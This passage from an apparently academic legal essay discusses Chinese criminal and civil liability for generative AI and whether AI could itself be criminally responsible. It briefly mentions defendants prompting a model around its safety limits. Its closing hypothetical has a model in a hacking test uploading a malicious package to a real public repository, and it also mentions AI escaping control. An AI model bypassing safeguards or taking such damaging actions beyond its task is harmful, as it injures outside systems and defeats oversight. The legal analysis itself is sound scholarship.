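Substantive control is a useful test for a company that has tuned a system to produce a particular kind of material. It would be too broad on its own for general-purpose chatbots, because their providers also set the framework in which people use them. Zheng's group was culpable because it used this control to defeat the safeguards for profit. The Yuyao judge, Zhu Zhanglin, also warned that counting images can exaggerate guilt when one click produces many. She would distinguish mass production from generation on request, and public distribution from private interaction.

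Zhong Ruiyou (2026), the chief prosecutor of Jinhua in Zhejiang, instead uses the Shanghai case in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行* as an example of AI producing illegal content without a clear illegal instruction from a human. But he also says that the defendants deliberately wrote prompts to get around the model's safety limits, so the case is better evidence of human intent than of a machine acting independently.

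### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

Under the opinions of 7 September 2026, judges are to punish intentional offences strictly but treat innovative conduct in AI research and use with caution. Jiang Peishan (2026) reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* that the court's adjudication committee asked for a stronger message on crime and that the drafters added Article 20 in response. That article confirms that people who use AI to commit crimes are criminally liable, but its example involves driver assistance, not generative AI.

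The example still fits Liu's rule that a user who misuses a lawful system is responsible. An Ranran (2026), in *读懂最高法新规*, links it to a guiding case in which a drunk man fitted a device to bypass his car's safety monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. The court convicted him of dangerous driving and did not accept that driver assistance had replaced him as the driver.

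For generative AI, the opinions set a civil notice-and-action rule. If a model produces content that violates someone's reputation or privacy, the victim can notify the provider, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity. The provider is liable if it then fails to take necessary measures in time. A user who maliciously prompts the model to cause harm is also liable. Zhou Jiahai, the head of the court's research office, said in a CCTV News report that providers cannot predict and review everything their models generate, but can act once they receive notice.

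Jiang Peishan adds that a provider may be liable without notice if the infringement is obvious. The relevant provision of the Civil Code applies to a provider that knew or should have known of the infringement. The aiding offence requires actual knowledge, though a court may infer it from the circumstances. A company that carelessly overlooks obvious abuse could therefore owe compensation without committing that crime.

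The opinions also require developers who deny copyright infringement to produce evidence about their training data and how the model works. China Youth Daily (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, quotes the judge Li Jian as saying that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. Criminal investigators face a similar problem, and Zhong proposes clearer rules for presuming fault. But in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt, so judges cannot apply the copyright rule and convict a developer merely for failing to explain its model.

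## Could generative AI itself be criminally responsible, and do his categories still fit?

Liu thinks that today's generative AI cannot be guilty of a crime, but that its successors might be. In the afterword to Liu's 2019 article, Matsumiya describes him as the most positive of three scholars on whether AI could be criminally responsible, with the Taiwanese scholar Zhang Liqing the most sceptical and Matsumiya himself in between. Liu extended the argument to generative AI in a 2024 article in *Legal Forum*.

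### The argument of 2024

Liu begins by predicting that ChatGPT and similar systems will cause a surge in productivity and so change the relations of production, the Marxist term for how a society organises work and ownership. He classes these systems as weak AI, but says they may widen the range of who or what can be criminally responsible.

He then considers four common reasons for excluding AI from criminal responsibility and denies that any of them settles the matter. He explains why in earlier work, including a 2019 reply to his critics that Liu Renwen quotes in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* (2020), an article on AI and criminal risk.

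| Objection | Liu Xianquan's answer | What he would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not human | Neither is a company, and courts convict companies | That AI resembles a company in the way that matters |
| AI has no life | Neither does a company | The same |
| AI has no human brain | Brain-like technology could let a machine judge and control its conduct | That some machine really has this capacity |
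| No existing punishment fits AI | Legislators can create new ones, as they did for organisations | That the new measures would really punish the AI |

Answering these four objections does not show that AI can be criminally responsible. A pocket calculator also lacks humanity, life and a brain, and no existing punishment fits it, but rejecting those objections would not show that it could be criminally responsible. In *AI責任肯定論の動向* (2022), Kōki Nezu makes a similar point about earlier writing on robots. He says that articles from around 2014 had shown only that there were surprisingly few arguments against AI responsibility, and had not seriously tried to establish it.

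Liu tries to supply the missing reason with free will. He suggests that generative AI, like human beings, may be subject to both natural law and moral law, a distinction that comes from Immanuel Kant. Natural law works from outside, through cause and effect, as when gravity makes someone who trips fall. Moral law is law that a free being gives itself, as when someone returns a lost wallet because they accept the principle that it is right. Liu argues that if AI is subject to both, we can presume that it may have free will, and so may meet the most basic condition for criminal responsibility.

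The argument depends mostly on its first step, that AI is subject to moral law. For Kant, a being bound by the moral law must already be free, so this step comes close to assuming the conclusion. AI's behaviour is weak evidence for the first step. A chatbot that refuses to write a scam script does what morality requires, but developers train models to refuse, so the refusal may simply be an effect of that training and, in Liu's terms, follow natural law rather than moral law.

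Courts presume that adults can choose freely, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a thief's decision was free of prior causes. Sun Wanhuai, a colleague of Liu's in Shanghai, calls free will as the basis of criminal responsibility a "sweet illusion" in *一种“甜蜜的错觉”:自由意志是刑事责任的基础*. In his view, free will is an assumption, while the influence of circumstances on people is often real. This makes it harder to justify requiring proof of free will in AI, since nobody has proved it in humans.

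But it does not justify extending the presumption to AI. Judges know what an ordinary adult can understand, and they use psychiatric evidence to identify exceptions. They have no ordinary responsible machine to compare an AI system with. Liu also defines weak AI as having no will of its own and puts ChatGPT in that category, so his argument is consistent only if it concerns later systems.

### Ye Liangfang's objections

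Zhen Hang argues in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定* (2024) that criminal law theory will reason in circles unless it draws on cognitive science, and concludes that AI only simulates the lower levels of human cognition. The warning about circular reasoning applies to Liu, because his definition of strong AI already includes the capacity that criminal responsibility requires.

In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (2019), Ye Liangfang, a law professor at Zhejiang University, thinks strong AI will never exist, because machines cannot have the necessary cognition, consciousness or emotion. Ye quotes Liu and agrees with him that people should answer for crimes involving weak AI. Ye also criticises other sceptics for objecting to present systems when Liu's claim is about future ones.

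Ye's argument about cognition is much weaker now. Ye wrote that AI was good only at single tasks such as Go and lacked common sense. A three-year-old knows that moving a toy block does not change its colour, but Ye thought programmers would have to spell out an unmanageable number of such facts for AI. General-purpose models now translate, write software and answer everyday questions without anyone having listed those facts.

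Better performance does not answer the argument about consciousness. Ye holds that consciousness cannot arise in a machine by itself and that people cannot put it there, partly because human consciousness develops as a child grows up among other people, and machines have no childhood. But Ye also says that scientists know very little about how the brain produces consciousness, which makes it difficult to justify the claim that machines will never be conscious.

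Ye adds that a machine people can switch off has no will of its own. This does not follow, since a prisoner locked in a cell still has a will.

The objection about emotion is that punishment is meant to deter, and an AI that enjoys nothing and fears nothing would not respond to the threat. Ye draws on Jeremy Bentham, who explained human conduct by pleasure and pain, and on the German jurist Feuerbach, who thought the threat of punishment should outweigh the attraction of crime. Ye compares punishing an AI to the animal trials of medieval and early modern Europe. In 1522, for example, a church court at Autun in France tried rats for eating barley, though the rats could not connect the trial with what they had done.

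In the passage that Liu Renwen quotes from the 2019 reply, Liu Xianquan argues that life cannot be a necessary condition for criminal responsibility, because companies can be criminally responsible and are not alive. This does not answer Ye's main objections, which rest on consciousness and emotion. Ye had also already considered the company comparison. Human directors make a company's decisions, and a fine affects its shareholders, giving them a reason to improve how it is run. Liu Xianquan's strong AI is supposed to act independently of people, so punishing it would not have the same effect.

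In his 2019 article on criminal responsibility, Liu gives a more relevant answer to Ye's objection about emotion. He argues that gradual technical progress can suddenly produce a difference in kind, and that robots may one day have human-like feelings and a sense of touch. If they do, Ye's objection would lose much of its force. But Liu relies on a general principle about change and doesn't explain how computation would produce feelings.

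### How a court might punish an AI

In the same article, Liu grades his punishments for AI by the harm it has done, from deleting data to destroying a robot. He likens deleting the data an AI needed for its crime to cutting off a murderer's hands. Changing the AI's program would remove its independent capacity for recognition and control, so that it could act only within limits people set. Engineers would re-educate a robot with a body by reloading it with ethical and legal rules. Courts could fine AI or confiscate its property if a future law let it own any, and could take away its political rights if it ever gained them.

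Liu Yanhong replies that repair shops already delete data and replace programs every day without anyone convicting the device first. She sees neither condemnation nor suffering in these measures. Liu Xianquan argues that legislators should define the crime first and devise the penalty later. This explains why the criminal code can change, but it leaves her objection unanswered because it does not explain why deleting data would count as punishment.

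Another problem with altering the program is that the court would remove the independent capacity for recognition and control that was its basis for convicting the AI. In Liu's terms, it would turn strong AI back into weak AI. This could make the system safer, but it resembles sentencing a person to lose their sanity. Even deleting data would be difficult, because what a trained model has learned is spread across the numbers in its network. Engineers may not be able to remove one ability without affecting others, and copies of the model may still be running elsewhere.

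Liu Renwen asks why the designers did not write the program differently at the start if changing it would prevent further crimes. He also doubts that people could destroy an AI that had escaped their control. He holds that the capacity for recognition and control is necessary but not sufficient for criminal responsibility, since animals have some of it and courts do not convict them.

Liu Renwen would use security measures, which aim to prevent harm and do not require guilt. A court could consult technical experts and order them to remove the danger if there were evidence that a system had seriously harmed people and would keep doing so. This would achieve most of what Liu Xianquan wants from his punishments, and a judge would not have to decide whether a machine has free will.

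### Is this a false problem?

Liu Yanhong objects to the whole debate in her 2019 review, calling AI's legal personality a false problem that scholars have built on publicity and science fiction. She does not name Liu Xianquan, but several of the ideas she criticizes appear in his work.

Liu Yanhong says the cash machine, which China first had in 1987, has nothing to do with AI because it repeats an automatic process and makes no choices of its own. Liu Xianquan had cited Sophia, a talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017, and a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament for "electronic persons" as foreign support for recognising strong AI, though he admitted that neither involved a machine with a will. Liu Yanhong considers Sophia's citizenship a publicity stunt. The European proposal is not much better as evidence, since it concerned compensation for damage, not guilt.

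She also ridicules the idea that it is safer to prepare for strong AI in case it arrives, and asks whether lawyers should draft rules for aliens too. She adds that if strong AI were more intelligent than people, it might not accept the laws they wrote for it. Liu Xianquan had defended such preparation earlier in 2019, partly because legislation takes a long time. His reply to the critics and her review both appeared in the fifth issues of their journals that year, so neither is likely to be a response to the other.

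In a direct reply to Liu Yanhong, Liu Renwen argues that the risks are real, citing a worker's death at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015 and fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber cars. But she had already discussed the factory death and called the robot ordinary automatic machinery. He also agrees with her that AI should not be a subject of criminal responsibility. His examples show that lawyers need to deal with harm caused by machines, but not that a machine could be guilty.

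### Weak AI as a worker

In his August 2026 article on property crime, Liu Xianquan says the world is moving from the era of weak AI to that of strong AI. He also gives weak AI a new role, drawing on John Locke's theory that people acquire property through labour. He argues that a cash machine is only a tool in someone else's work and contributes no thought of its own, whereas generative AI can itself do the labour that creates property. He says the only reason it cannot own the result is that the law does not yet recognise it as a holder of rights. In the strong AI era, he wants the law gradually to recognise AI as both a holder of rights and a subject of criminal responsibility.

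This is hard to reconcile with his 2019 view that weak AI is merely a human tool. In his argument about the cash machine, he assumes that something is either a tool or a worker. If generative AI is now a worker, it is more than a tool, yet because it lacks a will, he holds only people responsible for its crimes.

The two views are compatible if labour does not require a will, as when a horse ploughs a field without being responsible for anything. But Locke then gives little support to the idea that AI is a future owner, because he assigned the grass a horse eats and the turf a servant cuts to their master. In his theory, people own what they make because they first own themselves and their labour, and an AI without a will would have no such claim.

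He Ping and Liu Jikun, who work at Liu Xianquan's university, are more cautious in *法域协调视角下生成式人工智能产物涉知识产权问题研究* (2024). They argue that generative AI cannot express emotion, so its output does not count as a work under copyright law. They expect strong AI with emotions to arrive eventually, and think it could then be either an offender or a victim.

Giving AI property rights would fill a gap in Liu Xianquan's theory of punishment, since an AI with assets could pay a fine. It would also create difficulties. Liu Yanhong had already asked whether an AI with copyright could sue on its own behalf, and whether its developers would need its consent to change its program.

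Liu Xianquan uses "transition" to mean a period of history, so he need not think that any current system has a partial will. But his scheme has no rule for a system that falls between weak and strong AI. Wei Yidong, a philosopher at Shanxi University, argues in *人工智能发展如何抉择* (2025) that the usual division lacks a middle stage, and proposes one for systems that are neither mindless nor fully minded. This stage might describe the transition better, but a judge would still have to decide whether such a system could be guilty.

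### Acting outside the programming

Suppose an AI company tests how well its model can hack. The company tells the model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The model gives too little weight to signs that its surroundings are real, and uploads a malicious package to a public software repository. The package damages other people's systems, although nobody at the company intended harm.

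Liu's criterion for strong AI is whether a system acts on its own will, outside its programming. He does not apply it to this invented case himself, and the result depends on what "programming" means. If it means the trained network, the upload is inside it, because everything a model does is computed by that network. If it means what the developers intended, the upload is outside it, but so is every mistake a model makes. If it means the instructions for the test, the answer is mixed, because the task involves hacking but only in a simulation.

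With conventional software, an investigator can compare what a program did with the rules its programmers wrote. Developers of a language model adjust billions of numbers until its output improves, and do not write most of its rules themselves. Liu acknowledged in 2019 that scientists cannot explain which part of a neural network produced a given result, and this makes the boundary of its "programming" hard to locate.

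His discussion of an earlier system suggests a very strict test. In 2018, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a program called Norman on images and text about death, and it learned to describe things in disturbing ways. Liu said that Norman had no will of its own because its descriptions depended on the researchers' data and program. Every language model's output also depends on its developers' data and program, so by this standard even a far more capable model would remain weak AI.

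The upload would not show that the model has a will, either. Recklessness involves knowingly taking a risk, and a model that gives too little weight to a clue may only have made a poor prediction. Even a human tester who believed the target was a simulation might lack the intent to harm a real system.

Under Liu Xianquan's scheme, the model would therefore be a tool, and a court would consider whether the people who ran the test were criminally liable. They did not mean to harm outside systems, though they may have been careless. China's main offences of breaking into or damaging computer systems require intent, so probably nobody would be guilty of them if the case arose there. A security measure of the kind Liu Renwen proposes could still require the company to fix the problem.

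Zhou Guangquan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (2026) that AI technology cannot be used without human involvement, and that negligence should depend on whether its designers and makers could control the risk. He says they should plan reasonable safeguards in advance, given the technology available at the time. In the invented case, a court would ask whether the testers should have checked the internet connection and what would have stopped a model that reached a real system.

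Evidence from Chinese courts also supports this approach. A study of 220 judgments, *涉人工智能案件的审判难点及应对思路*, concludes that the categories of AI that courts have borrowed do not meet their needs. It proposes classifying AI by whether people could foresee its specific results and risks. The same model might then fall into different categories in different cases, which would be untidy as a way to classify technology. But a judge could assess foreseeability from test records, warnings and expert evidence, whereas Liu's distinction between weak and strong AI requires the judge to decide whether the AI has a will.
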